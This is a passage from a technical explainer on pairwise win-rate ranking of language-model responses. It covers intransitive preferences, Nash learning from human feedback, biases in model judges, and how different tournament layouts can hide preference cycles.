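# Ranking language-model responses by pairwise win rate, and training on those rankings when preferences are not transitive

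## Why some preferences cannot be written as scores

Pairwise win-rate ranking orders several answers that a language model gives to the same prompt. A judge compares the answers two at a time, and the answers that beat the others more often rank higher. The judge may be a group of people, a model trained to predict people's choices, or a language model instructed to pick the better answer. Developers can then train the model to produce more of what ranked high and less of what ranked low.

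Suppose the prompt asks for an explanation of inflation that a twelve-year-old could follow, and the model produces a pool of four responses, A, B, C and D. Few people could score each response from 0 to 100, but most could say which of two they would rather give to a child. Researchers collect comparisons largely because they are easier to give than scores. Problems arise when someone tries to convert the comparisons into scores.

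### One score per response

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes that conversion early. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the steps in a survey. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to give every response a single number. The language model then trains to produce responses with high numbers, under a penalty for drifting too far from a reference policy, typically the model as it stood before this stage. ("Policy" here means the model as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

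The link between labels and numbers is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response i has one score, r(i), and that the difference between two scores fixes the outcome of a comparison:

P(i,j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(i) − r(j))))

P(i,j) is the probability that the judge prefers i to j. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.73 when i's score is one point higher. Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the recorded labels are most probable. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that scoring K responses takes K runs of the reward model, while a model that reads two responses at once needs a number of runs that grows with the square of K.

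The price of this economy fits in two lines, and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) contains much the same two:

- If the judge usually prefers A to B and usually prefers B to C, then r(A) > r(B) and r(B) > r(C).
- Therefore r(A) > r(C), and the judge must usually prefer A to C.

A judge's preferences are transitive if, whenever the judge usually prefers response A to B and B to C, the judge also usually prefers A to C. If the judge usually prefers C to A instead, the preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two preferences also determine the strength of the third, because their odds multiply. If A beats B 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and B beats C 60% of the time (3 to 2), then A must beat C with odds of 7 to 2, or about 78% of the time.

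A different formula does not help. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) required only that the response the majority prefers have the higher score, by any margin. They proved that, when no pair is exactly tied, such scores exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. If a finite pool has no cycle, some response must be unbeaten, because otherwise one could keep moving from each response to one that beats it and eventually reach the same response twice, which would make a cycle. The unbeaten response gets the top score, and repeating the process with the rest gives each of them a lower one.

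Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times out of three, and all pairs are compared equally often. By symmetry, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on cyclic preferences did no better than random guessing. Their own model, which represents each response by a vector instead of a single number, was almost always right. Uneven data can hide the Bradley–Terry model's failure. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a data set that compares A with B and B with C but never A with C. The fit then ranks A over B over C, and the data lack the comparison that would contradict it.

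### How consistent judges produce a cycle

Cycles may sound like a symptom of careless judging. They need not be, and the classic case involves no carelessness at all. Let three annotators each hold a firm order of preference:

- the first prefers A to B to C;
- the second prefers B to C to A;
- the third prefers C to A to B.

Suppose three annotators rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. This is known as Condorcet's paradox. The three rankings don't have to be equally common. In the version that Pásztor and colleagues give, each ranking is held by one type of annotator, and the cycle appears whenever every type makes up less than half the population. A cycle can also arise when each person has real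 scores in mind. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) construct an example in which three people each give three responses numerical scores, but their pooled choices form a cycle with every preference at two thirds. No single set of scores can represent those pooled preferences, even though each person's own preferences come from scores.

A single judge can produce the same cycle as the three annotators by comparing responses on more than one quality. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, give the example of a rule that prefers whichever option is better on two of three features, and credit the underlying observation to the mathematician Kenneth May. Suppose the explanations of inflation rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on clarity, and C, A, B on brevity. A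 judge who follows the rule prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that in many situations no utility scale could reflect individuals' preferences even approximately, because any such scale needs transitivity.

Preferences based on only two qualities can form a cycle if the judge switches between them. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) imagined an employer who cares most about intelligence but distrusts small differences in test scores, and so chooses by experience when the intelligence scores are close. Similarly, a judge of responses might choose the more accurate one if accuracy differs by more than one point, and the clearer one otherwise. If X has accuracy 2 and clarity 6, Y has 3 and 4, and Z has 4 and 2, then X beats Y and Y beats Z on clarity, because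 the accuracy gap in each pair is only one point. Z beats X on accuracy, because the gap between them is two points, so the three choices form a cycle even though each is sensible on its own.

Tversky also produced such cycles in an experiment. He offered students pairs of gambles drawn from a series of five, running from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, and showed the odds only as sectors of a disc, so that small differences were hard to read. From 18 students he picked the 8 whose initial choices fitted the expected pattern, then gave each of them every pair twenty times over five weeks. Six of the eight produced cycles. They tended to choose the larger payoff when two gambles were close together in the series, and the better odds when they were far apart. One student described this rule afterwards and still doubted that it could lead to intransitive choices. Since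 Tversky selected his subjects for the pattern, the experiment is evidence that such cycles can occur, but it is a poor guide to how often they do.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober dispute even that reading in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies, and argued that most of it is compatible with people who hold a transitive order at every moment but not always the same one. They illustrate this with an academic adviser who always picks the nearest of three meeting places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and over many weeks she picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. Her orders on the three days match those of Condorcet's three voters. The objection matters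 a good deal for psychology and for the question of whether anyone is irrational, but less for training a language model, because the recorded frequencies form a cycle on either account and a single score per response fails to fit them.

### The running example

A preference matrix keeps information that scores discard by recording the comparisons themselves. It is a table P whose entry P(i,j) is the probability that the judge prefers response i to response j, so P(i,j) + P(j,i) = 1. A formula like Bradley–Terry's turns any set of scores into such a table, but many tables cannot be derived from any set of scores. A response's win rate is its average probability of being preferred to the other responses in the pool, which is the average of its row without the comparison with itself.

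For the four explanations of inflation, let the matrix be as follows. Each entry gives the probability that the row's response beats the column's.

| | A | B | C | D | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.683 |
| **B** | 0.30 | – | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.533 |
| **C** | 0.55 | 0.40 | – | 0.80 | 0.583 |
| **D** | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | – | 0.200 |

A's win rate, for instance, is (0.70 + 0.45 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.683. A, B and C all beat D, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Given how often A beats B and B beats C, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C about 78% of the time, but the actual rate is 45%.

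Twenty annotators can produce exactly these numbers even if each has a fixed order of preference. From best to worst, five have the order CADB, four ABDC, four BCAD, two ABCD, two BCDA, two ACBD and one ACDB.

Sorting by win rate gives the order A, C, B, D. A comes first even though C beats it head to head, because C beats A only narrowly and loses to B, while A beats B and has a larger margin over D than C does. The ranking also puts C above B, although B wins their direct comparison, so it contradicts two of the six majority preferences. The order A, B, C, D would contradict only one. Win rate favors large margins across the whole pool, and other ranking rules balance margins against head-to-head results differently. But every order contradicts at least one majority preference, because whichever of A, B and C ranks highest loses to another of the three.

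No response in this pool beats every other response head to head. Such a response, called a Condorcet winner, would be the obvious candidate for the best answer.

### From best response to best policy

Without a Condorcet winner, every response loses to at least one other. But a model samples its responses, so it can spread its probability over several of them, and we can then ask which distribution is hardest to beat.

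To compare two policies, draw one response from each and let the judge choose. The probability that the first policy wins, averaged over all possible draws, plays the same role for policies that P(i,j) plays for responses. Now let two players each choose a policy, and let each player's payoff be the probability of winning the comparison. The game is symmetric, because both players have the same options, and the two payoffs always add up to 1. Munos and colleagues define the goal of training as the policy π that does best against its most damaging opponent π′:

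π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π beats π′) ]

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees a solution when there are finitely many responses, and the game's value is one half because the game is symmetric. The solution is an equilibrium policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. A player who always plays rock loses every round to one who always plays paper. A player who plays each move a third of the time wins a third of the rounds, draws a third and loses a third against any opponent. If a draw counts as half a win, this player's win rate is always one half.

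Liu and colleagues proved that, without exact ties, an equilibrium that always gives the same response exists if and only if the pool has a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. The equilibrium then consists of that response alone. A cycle among the other responses doesn't change this. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats each of them with probabilities between 0.51 and 0.53, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth. In the running example, the cycle is at the top, so the equilibrium policy has to divide its probability among A, B and C, and D gets none.

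Munos and colleagues argue that it can be desirable for a model to divide its probability among several responses. Their example is a population of three nearly equal groups whose preferences together form a cycle over three responses. If one group is slightly smaller than the others, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the first response highest, and training on those scores with no penalty for drift gives a model that produces only that response. If the same group is slightly larger, the model produces only the second. In both cases, the equilibrium policy gives each response close to a third of the probability, and changing the group's share by one percentage point changes each response's probability by at most one point. Pásztor and colleagues object that built-in randomness is a drawback where users need consistent, reliable answers. Both points seem right, and which matters more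 depends on the prompt. Variety does little harm when a user requests a poem but may do a lot when the user asks about a drug dose.

### Where the approach comes from

Voting theorists have worked on Condorcet's paradox since he published it in 1785. Halpern and colleagues trace the equilibrium idea to the mathematician Germain Kreweras, who proposed choosing a lottery over candidates instead of a single winner, and to Peter Fishburn, who worked out the theory. Voting theorists call the resulting lottery a maximal lottery.

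Machine learning came to the same place through search engines. Users' clicks are poor evidence of how good a page of results is, and better evidence of which of two pages is better. In 2009 Yisong Yue and colleagues turned this into the dueling-bandits problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best. Most of the early work assumed that a Condorcet winner existed. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, dropped the assumption and aimed for a randomized policy that beats or ties every other, which they named the von Neumann winner. (Their matrix runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even match, but carries the same information as P.)

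In a December 2023 preprint, Munos and colleagues applied the idea to language models, called it Nash learning from human feedback, and tested it on text summarization. They replaced the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first. A month later, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) started from the same game under another of its names from voting theory, the minimax winner, and tested it on simulated control tasks.

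For one prompt with a short list of possible responses, all these names describe the same solution, and a standard linear program finds it from the table. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so in practice, as Halpern and colleagues note, training approaches the equilibrium through self-play, in which a judge compares the model's responses with others from the same model.

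## Collecting the comparisons: the judge, the number of responses and the pairs

The running example supplied a complete preference matrix, but in practice developers have to fill it in, and every entry requires at least one judgment. They choose the judge, how many responses to sample for each prompt, and which pairs to compare. These choices determine how much work the comparisons take and how far the resulting win rates can be trusted.

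### People, small models and prompted models

People are the obvious judges when the aim is a model that people prefer, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) used MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers in which several people judged the same pairs. The judges were unanimous on 1,132 of 1,814 pairs, or 62%. Recording such disagreement is useful because an entry of 0.60 in the matrix can mean that 60% of people prefer the response. But estimating that share takes several people per pair, and training needs new judgments whenever the model produces new responses.

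Training therefore usually relies on a model as the judge. Some judges only compare responses. One example is PairRM, which Dongfu Jiang, Xiang Ren and Bill Yuchen Lin released in 2023 and which has only about 0.4 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and two responses and returns a number whose sign indicates the winner. Other judges are general language models that receive the two responses and written criteria, then reply with a verdict.

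Single-purpose judges are cheap, but irrelevant details can badly distort their verdicts. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested eight typed decision models, most of them language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer instead of text. Each was biased in at least three of twelve tests. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. However, these judges cost 37 times less than the language-model judges of 2026 and repeated their verdicts more reliably. They may suit a job with thousands of comparisons, but only after someone has checked them on that task, because training will reward whatever tone the judge scores higher.

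*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested how well 21 prompted models, released up to April 2026, agree with people. On the MT-Bench pairs that people had not called ties, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap, because 85% agreement on two equally common labels would still give a kappa of 0.70. Much of the rest probably comes from pairs that people did call ties.

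### Position bias and asking in both orders

Judges also tend to favor a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman and colleagues measured this position bias by showing every pair in both orders, so that an unbiased judge would pick the first position exactly half the time. The judge's actual rate differed from one half by 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so Qwen favored one position about 69% of the time. Asking a judge the same question again doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most biased judges, yet both scored at least 0.95 on agreement with their own earlier verdicts.

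The newest judges look better on this count. Lukassen and colleagues found that the language models of 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when the answers swapped places, while all eight typed decision models did. But the size of the bias depends heavily on the material:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest bias of 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test. In *BayesJudge* (2026), where it compared summaries, it chose the second position both times in 794 of the 908 cases in which order affected its verdict.
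- GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, contradicted itself on 78.7% of the pairs in one set of long texts, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).
- In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test on responses that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31% of the time on average. That test allowed ties, and a change from a tie to a preference counted as an error, which makes the figure higher than a forced choice would.

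The usual remedy is to ask twice and average:

P(i,j) = ½ × [P(i wins when shown first) + P(i wins when shown second)]

In the running example, A beats C with probability 0.45. Suppose the judge's probability of preferring a response rises by 0.10 when that response comes first. If A always comes first, the judge prefers it to C with probability 0.55. The cycle disappears and A looks like a Condorcet winner, beating every other response, only because of the order in the prompt. Asking in both orders gives 0.55 when A is first and 0.35 when it is second, which average to the correct 0.45.

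Another option is to ask the judge only once per pair, with the responses in random order, as in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which trains coding agents on comparisons of their attempts. This takes half as many judge calls as asking in both orders and gives the same average over many comparisons, but position bias remains as noise in each one.

Averaging over the two orders doesn't fully restore the margin between two responses. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score difference of 1 between the responses and a bonus of 2 for the first position. Without the bonus, the better response would win 73% of the time. With it, the better response wins 95% of the time in first position and 27% in second, for an average of 61%, which identifies the right winner but understates the margin. *OSCAR* (2026) measures this effect in real judges. After averaging, Llama-4-Scout's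 estimated sensitivity to differences in quality was only 54% of the value obtained by modeling the position bias explicitly, and gemma-3n-E4B's was 71%. This matters little for a method that uses only the direction of each preference, but one that uses the size of the win rate gets a weakened signal.

*PsychePass* (2026), which ranks language models as therapists, also found in pilot experiments that swapping the order was not enough. It therefore cut each dialogue into stages and alternated them, so that the judge read A's first stage, B's first, B's second and then A's second. This works for long texts with natural breaks but is less practical for a three-sentence explanation of inflation.

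### Ties, split verdicts and soft probabilities

If the judge prefers A in one order and C in the other, the simplest rule is to record a draw. *Reconstruction* (2026), a benchmark in which language models propose research ideas, extends this rule to two judges that each vote in both orders. A 4–0 vote gives 2 points to 0, a 3–1 vote gives 1.5 to 0.5, and a 2–2 vote gives each side 1. Models don't judge matches that involve their own ideas.

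A draw should count as half a win for each response. Otherwise P(i,j) and P(j,i) no longer add up to 1, and responses with many draws rank lower than they should.

Recording a draw discards information, however. Suppose the judge prefers A with 95% confidence in one order and C with 55% confidence in the other. The two hard verdicts cancel out, but the average probability favors A by 70% to 30%. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer "better", "equal" or "worse" in both orders. When they merged the two hard verdicts, the judge scored 56.7% on RewardBench, a test with known better answers, and 57.5% on MT-Bench. When they averaged the probabilities before deciding, it scored 73.1% and 78.1%, respectively.

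These soft probabilities come from the judge's output distribution. Before a language model writes "A" or "B", it assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment of a word. The soft probability for "A" is its probability divided by the combined probability of "A" and "B". Across all the formats that Wang and colleagues tried, including scoring responses one at a time, the average of the distribution was more accurate than the single most likely answer in 92 of 120 cases. The gain was large for weak judges and often small for strong ones. Forcing the judge to choose worked best, since a close call then shows up as a probability near 0.5. Offering an "equal" option did not help overall.

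Having a judge explain its reasoning before choosing can make its probabilities less informative. When GPT-4o did this, it put almost all the probability on one response, and the average standard deviation on RewardBench was 0.002, compared with 0.065 without an explanation. Its accuracy on RewardBench was also slightly lower with an explanation, at 88.6% against 90.5%, although on MT-Bench it was a little higher. Llama-3.1-8B needed the reasoning, and its RewardBench accuracy fell from 74.2% to 68.6% without it. All these judges date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current models, but the same mechanism should apply to any judge that settles on an answer in its reasoning before giving its probabilities.

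In the running example, if a judge always reports the majority preference as a hard vote, A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons, so their win rates are equal and the ranking can't separate them. The soft probabilities in the matrix do distinguish them, but a soft probability is the judge's confidence, which may differ from the share of people who would agree. Lukassen and colleagues found that even well-calibrated probabilities did not protect a judge from bias.

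### How many responses to compare

A pool of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes K(K−1) judgments per prompt. That is 20 for K = 5, 56 for K = 8 and 4,032 for K = 64.

The reason to pay for a larger pool is sampling error. Suppose a response meets K−1 opponents that the model sampled independently, and a single hard vote settles each comparison. Let w be the response's true win rate against the model's output in general. Each vote is 1 with probability w and 0 otherwise, so its variance is w(1−w), which is never more than ¼. Averaging K−1 independent votes divides the variance by K−1:

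standard error = √(w(1−w) / (K−1)) ≤ 1 / (2√(K−1))

The standard error can therefore be as high as 0.25 at K = 5 and 0.125 at K = 17. Halving the error takes four times as many opponents, which raises the number of pairs from 10 to 136.

Errors of this size are larger than most differences between responses. In the running example, A's win rate is only 0.10 above C's. With one hard vote per pair, a response finishes alone at the top only if it wins all three of its comparisons, because any other split of the six wins produces a tie for first place. A has a 0.70 × 0.45 × 0.90, or 28%, chance of doing so. C finishes alone at the top 18% of the time and B 13%, and there is a tie 41% of the time.

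Soft probabilities also help here because they remove the randomness of individual votes, leaving only the randomness in which opponents are drawn. Suppose A meets four opponents drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from B, C and D. The standard error of A's win rate is 0.23 with hard votes and 0.09 with exact soft probabilities. Reaching 0.09 with hard votes would take more than six times as many votes. The gain disappears if the probabilities are wrong, because a judge's bias does not average out.

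A ranking needs all of its win rates to be about right at once. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use a bound for this as one step in a longer proof. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that one response's win rate is off by more than t to 2·exp(−2(K−1)t²). Adding up that chance over all K responses gives

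P(at least one win rate is off by more than t) ≤ 2K · exp(−2(K−1)t²)

Adding up the chances of error is valid even when the errors depend on each other, as they do here because every win for one response is a loss for another. Aouad and colleagues assume Bradley–Terry preferences in the rest of their proof, but this step requires only independent votes, so it also holds when preferences form a cycle.

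Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for t gives a margin of 0.81 at K = 5, 0.45 at K = 17 and 0.25 at K = 64. The margin at K = 5 is too wide to be useful. Reducing the margin to 0.10 takes about 500 responses and nearly 125,000 pairs. These are worst-case bounds, and actual errors are usually smaller, but a single vote per pair can't support a confident ranking of a small pool.

If only the ranking within the pool matters, collecting repeated votes on each pair takes far fewer comparisons. Five responses with 67 independent votes per pair reach the same 0.10 margin with 670 votes. The votes have to be independent, for instance from different people, because a model that gives the same answer 67 times adds no information after the first.

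### Which pairs to compare

Comparing all pairs gives every response the same opponents, apart from itself, and fills in the whole matrix. Most alternatives compare fewer pairs to save money.

The method that needs the fewest comparisons compares one fixed response, the anchor, with each of the others, which takes K−1 comparisons for K responses. It measures how far each response is above or below the anchor, but two responses that both beat the anchor easily may be hard to tell apart.

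Sorting uses earlier results to skip comparisons. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, adapted merge sort, which splits the pool into halves, sorts each half and merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining response from each half. For 64 responses this takes at most 321 comparisons, against 2,016 for all pairs. In tests on 16 summaries, sorting typically matched Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with about 30% of the comparisons.

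Sorting saves comparisons by assuming that preferences are transitive, without checking. Language-model judges' preferences aren't always transitive, so Liu and colleagues added a version that keeps several candidate orders when the judge is uncertain. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, this version's rankings of summaries had a correlation of 0.42 with human rankings, compared with 0.36 for the basic version. With GPT-4-turbo, there was little difference.

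Tournaments are the other common way to save comparisons. In a knockout (single-elimination) tournament, each loser leaves and K−1 comparisons produce a winner. In a Swiss tournament, every response stays in, and each round pairs responses with similar records, ideally without rematches. R rounds take K × R/2 comparisons, as *HumorRank* (2026) notes for its ranking of language models by their jokes. A Swiss schedule saves few comparisons in small pools. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* compares all pairs in groups of fewer than five and uses a Swiss schedule for larger ones.

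Swiss schedules seem to reproduce the all-pairs ranking fairly well. In *PsychePass*, four Swiss rounds gave a ranking highly consistent with the all-pairs ranking at about half the cost. In *WATERFALL* (2026), a system that evolves and selects reward functions for training, the Swiss schedule picked the same top three as all pairs for $8.48 instead of $15.40. An even cheaper layout, at $2.97, was brittle and chose a different winner in one test. Both comparisons involve few candidates, and neither paper reports how often its judge's preferences formed a cycle.

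### ArenaRL

The most systematic comparison of layouts inside a training loop is in *ArenaRL* (January 2026), by Zhang, Chen and colleagues at Alibaba and its map service, Amap. They wanted to train agents for open-ended jobs such as planning a trip, where no answer key exists. Scoring responses individually had stopped being useful because, as the agent improved, most of its responses scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and repeated scores of one response varied about as much as the scores of different responses.

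ArenaRL has a judge, Qwen3-Max, read two responses together and score both on their reasoning, their use of tools and the final answer. It does this in both orders and adds up the scores, and the response with the higher total wins. The method then ranks the pool and rewards each response according to its rank. The five layouts differ in how they arrive at the ranking:

- **All pairs.** Each response meets every other, and the win rate decides.
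- **Anchor.** The model produces one response by always choosing the likeliest next word, and the judge compares the others with it.
- **Seeded single elimination.** The anchor comparisons give a provisional ranking. A knockout follows in which the top seed meets the bottom seed, so that strong responses don't eliminate each other early. How far a response gets decides its rank, and its average score breaks ties.
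- **Double elimination.** A response leaves after two defeats, and the first pairings are random.
- **Swiss.** Responses with identical records meet for about log₂K rounds. Wins decide the ranking, and the total wins of a response's opponents break ties.

Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each layout, using pools of eight, and measured how often its travel plans beat reference plans from strong commercial models. Before this training, its plans won 16.4% of the time.

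| Layout | Pairs compared at K = 8 | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination | about 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeded single elimination came within half a point of all pairs with half as many comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues chose it for their main experiments. They describe it as nearly as accurate as all pairs, but the evidence is indirect because they compared the trained models and did not report how often two layouts ranked the same pool the same way.

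Seeded elimination's advantage comes entirely from one of the five kinds of task, the search for nearby places, where it reached 69.9% and Swiss reached 43.0%. Over the other four, every layout averages between 23% and 25%, and seeded elimination is the lowest. There is only one figure per layout and no measure of the variation between training runs, so the order in the table could easily change on another set of tasks.

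Pool size made a much bigger difference. With seeded elimination, the trained model's win rate was 20.8% with pools of two, 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with sixteen. GRPO and GSPO, two standard methods that scored each response separately, reached 16.4% and 17.2%. On a second task, writing research reports, ArenaRL's win rate was 64.3%, while GRPO and GSPO each had 25.2%. The model trained with ArenaRL finished a valid report 99% of the time, compared with 17% for GRPO and 21% for GSPO.

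Pairwise comparison doesn't account for all of that gain. The judge read the reasoning and tool calls for ArenaRL, but only the final answer for the standard methods. Qwen3-Max was also the judge in training and one of the two judges in the final test, so the trained model may have partly learned Qwen3-Max's preferences. Human evaluators agreed with the test verdicts 73.9% of the time, which is reassuring but doesn't rule this out.

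### Tournament-GRPO

In *Tournament-GRPO* (May 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues dealt with unlucky draws by repeating the knockout instead of seeding it. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. The method shuffles them, divides them into groups of two or four, and has the judge pick one winner from each pair or two from each group of four. Winners get a point and advance. The tournament then runs again with a new shuffle, up to eight times, and the method adds up each response's points.

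With pairs, one tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judgments. Three tournaments take 21, against 28 for all pairs. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and scored it on Deep Research Bench, a set of long research tasks. After the first pass through the training data, the results were as follows:

| Method | Judgments per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
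| Separate scores (average of five methods) | 8 | 11.5 hours | 38.98 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 |
| One tournament | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.40 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.01 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 |
| Four tournaments | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.33 |

Oddly, a partial set of comparisons beat the full set by six points. This may be because a knockout concentrates the reward at the top, giving the winner 3 points, the runner-up 2, two responses 1 and the other four nothing, whereas win rates spread it more evenly. Position bias may also explain the gap. The all-pairs method used 28 judgments for 28 pairs, so it compared each pair in only one order. The tournaments shuffled the responses before every round, which turns position bias into noise.

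The results also vary widely between settings and between passes. After the second pass, the version with three tournaments had dropped to 47.81, below all pairs at 50.57, while four tournaments reached 55.04. GDPO, one of the methods with separate scores, was slightly higher than all pairs at 50.71. The best result, 55.09, came from groups of four with eight tournaments, a setting that had scored 41.17 after the first pass. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the headline gain of 4.5 points compares the best of ten tournament settings with all pairs.

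Repeated tournaments are a reasonable way to save judgments, but this table is not a reliable basis for choosing the number of repeats. When a judge that had played no part in training rescored the models from the first pass, all four tournament versions in the table beat the all-pairs version, by 3 to 8 points. On a separate set of medical questions, only the version with two tournaments beat all pairs, by 52.54 to 51.69, and the other three scored slightly below all pairs.

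### Layouts that can hide a cycle

Detecting a three-way cycle requires comparing all three of its pairs. Only the all-pairs layout guarantees these comparisons for every set of three responses in the pool.

No cycle of any length can appear in a single knockout or the anchor layout, because each connects K responses with the minimum of K−1 comparisons, and a cycle would need at least one more. Seeded single elimination combines the two sets of comparisons, so a cycle that includes the anchor can appear, but a three-way cycle among the other responses still can't, because the knockout never compares all three pairs.

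Sorting hides cycles just as thoroughly. In a merge sort, the winner of each comparison ends up above the loser in the final order, so the recorded results never contradict the ranking. Suppose the judge in the running example always reports the majority preference. If the sort starts with the pairs A–B and C–D, the result is C, A, B, D, without comparing B with C. Starting with B–C and A–D gives A, B, C, D, without comparing A with C. Starting with A–C and B–D gives B, C, A, D, without comparing A with B. Each time, the sort skips the one comparison that would have revealed the cycle, and the starting pairs alone determine which response comes first. A knockout on these four has the same flaw, because the winner is whichever of A, B and C meets D in the first round.

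A Swiss tournament eliminates no one, but it still needs at least three rounds to record a three-way cycle, because each response plays only once per round and any two of the cycle's three comparisons share a response. Three rounds are not enough if, as in ArenaRL, only responses with identical records meet. If A beats B in the first round, and C, which also won its first match, beats A in the second, then C has two wins and B has at most one, so they don't meet in the third. If B and C meet in the second round instead, both having lost their first matches, B's win leaves C with two defeats. A has at least one win, so A and C don't meet in the third. With eight responses and three rounds, this format therefore cannot record a three-way cycle, although it can record a cycle of four. Double elimination can reveal some cycles, depending on the draw.

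Repeating a knockout with new draws, as Tournament-GRPO does, eventually covers more pairs. In the running example, A, B and C each total three points across the three possible draws, so the totals alone don't distinguish the cycle from three equally good responses. Comparing responses in groups of four loses even more information, because the judge picks two winners without ranking them.

One safeguard is to keep the individual results and, after the tournament, run the missing comparisons among the top three or four responses. This reveals any cycle among them and takes at most three more comparisons for three responses, or six for four.

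## Telling real preference cycles from judging errors

Suppose response A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The judge may have misjudged one of the three pairs, so training on the cycle would add noise. But all three verdicts may be right, and then deleting any of them would discard a correct judgment. Researchers disagree about which explanation is more common.

### The case for random error

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, attribute most cycles to random error. The judge compares every pair in a pool of four responses, and the pool contains a cycle if going from winner to loser can lead back to the starting response. The cycle incidence rate is the share of pools with at least one cycle. On RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with one good answer and three worse ones, the rate ranged from 5.0% for GPT-5.2 to 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

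A tie adds no arrow between two responses, so a judge that calls more ties gets a lower cycle rate. With one set of instructions, Qwen3-32B picked the right answer 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of pools. With another, it picked the right answer 76.8% of the time and produced cycles in 2.3% of pools.

The argument that these cycles are errors uses a noise model in which the responses have a true order and each comparison independently agrees with that order with the same probability p, which is above one half. Every cycle must then contain at least one mistake, and the worst mistakes appear in the most cycles. If the judge prefers the worst response in a pool to the best, each response in between completes a three-way cycle whenever its own two comparisons are correct, which has probability p². A correct comparison can only be part of a cycle if another comparison is wrong.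 In large pools, a mistake of this kind therefore appears in at least p/(1−p) times as many cycles as a correct comparison, or nine times as many when p is 0.9. The next section covers a method that deletes cycles before training for this reason.

The noise model assumes that a true order exists, so it can't be used to show that cycles are errors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that preferences can be truly cyclic when responses excel in different ways, and that their method may then remove valid judgments.

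### How many cycles noise produces

Let X, Y and Z be three responses in their true order, and let e be the probability that the judge gets any one comparison wrong. There are two ways to record a cycle:

- X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X takes one mistake, on X and Z. Its probability is (1−e)² × e.
- Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z takes two mistakes, on the other two pairs. Its probability is e² × (1−e).

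Adding these gives

P(cycle) = (1−e)²e + e²(1−e) = e(1−e)

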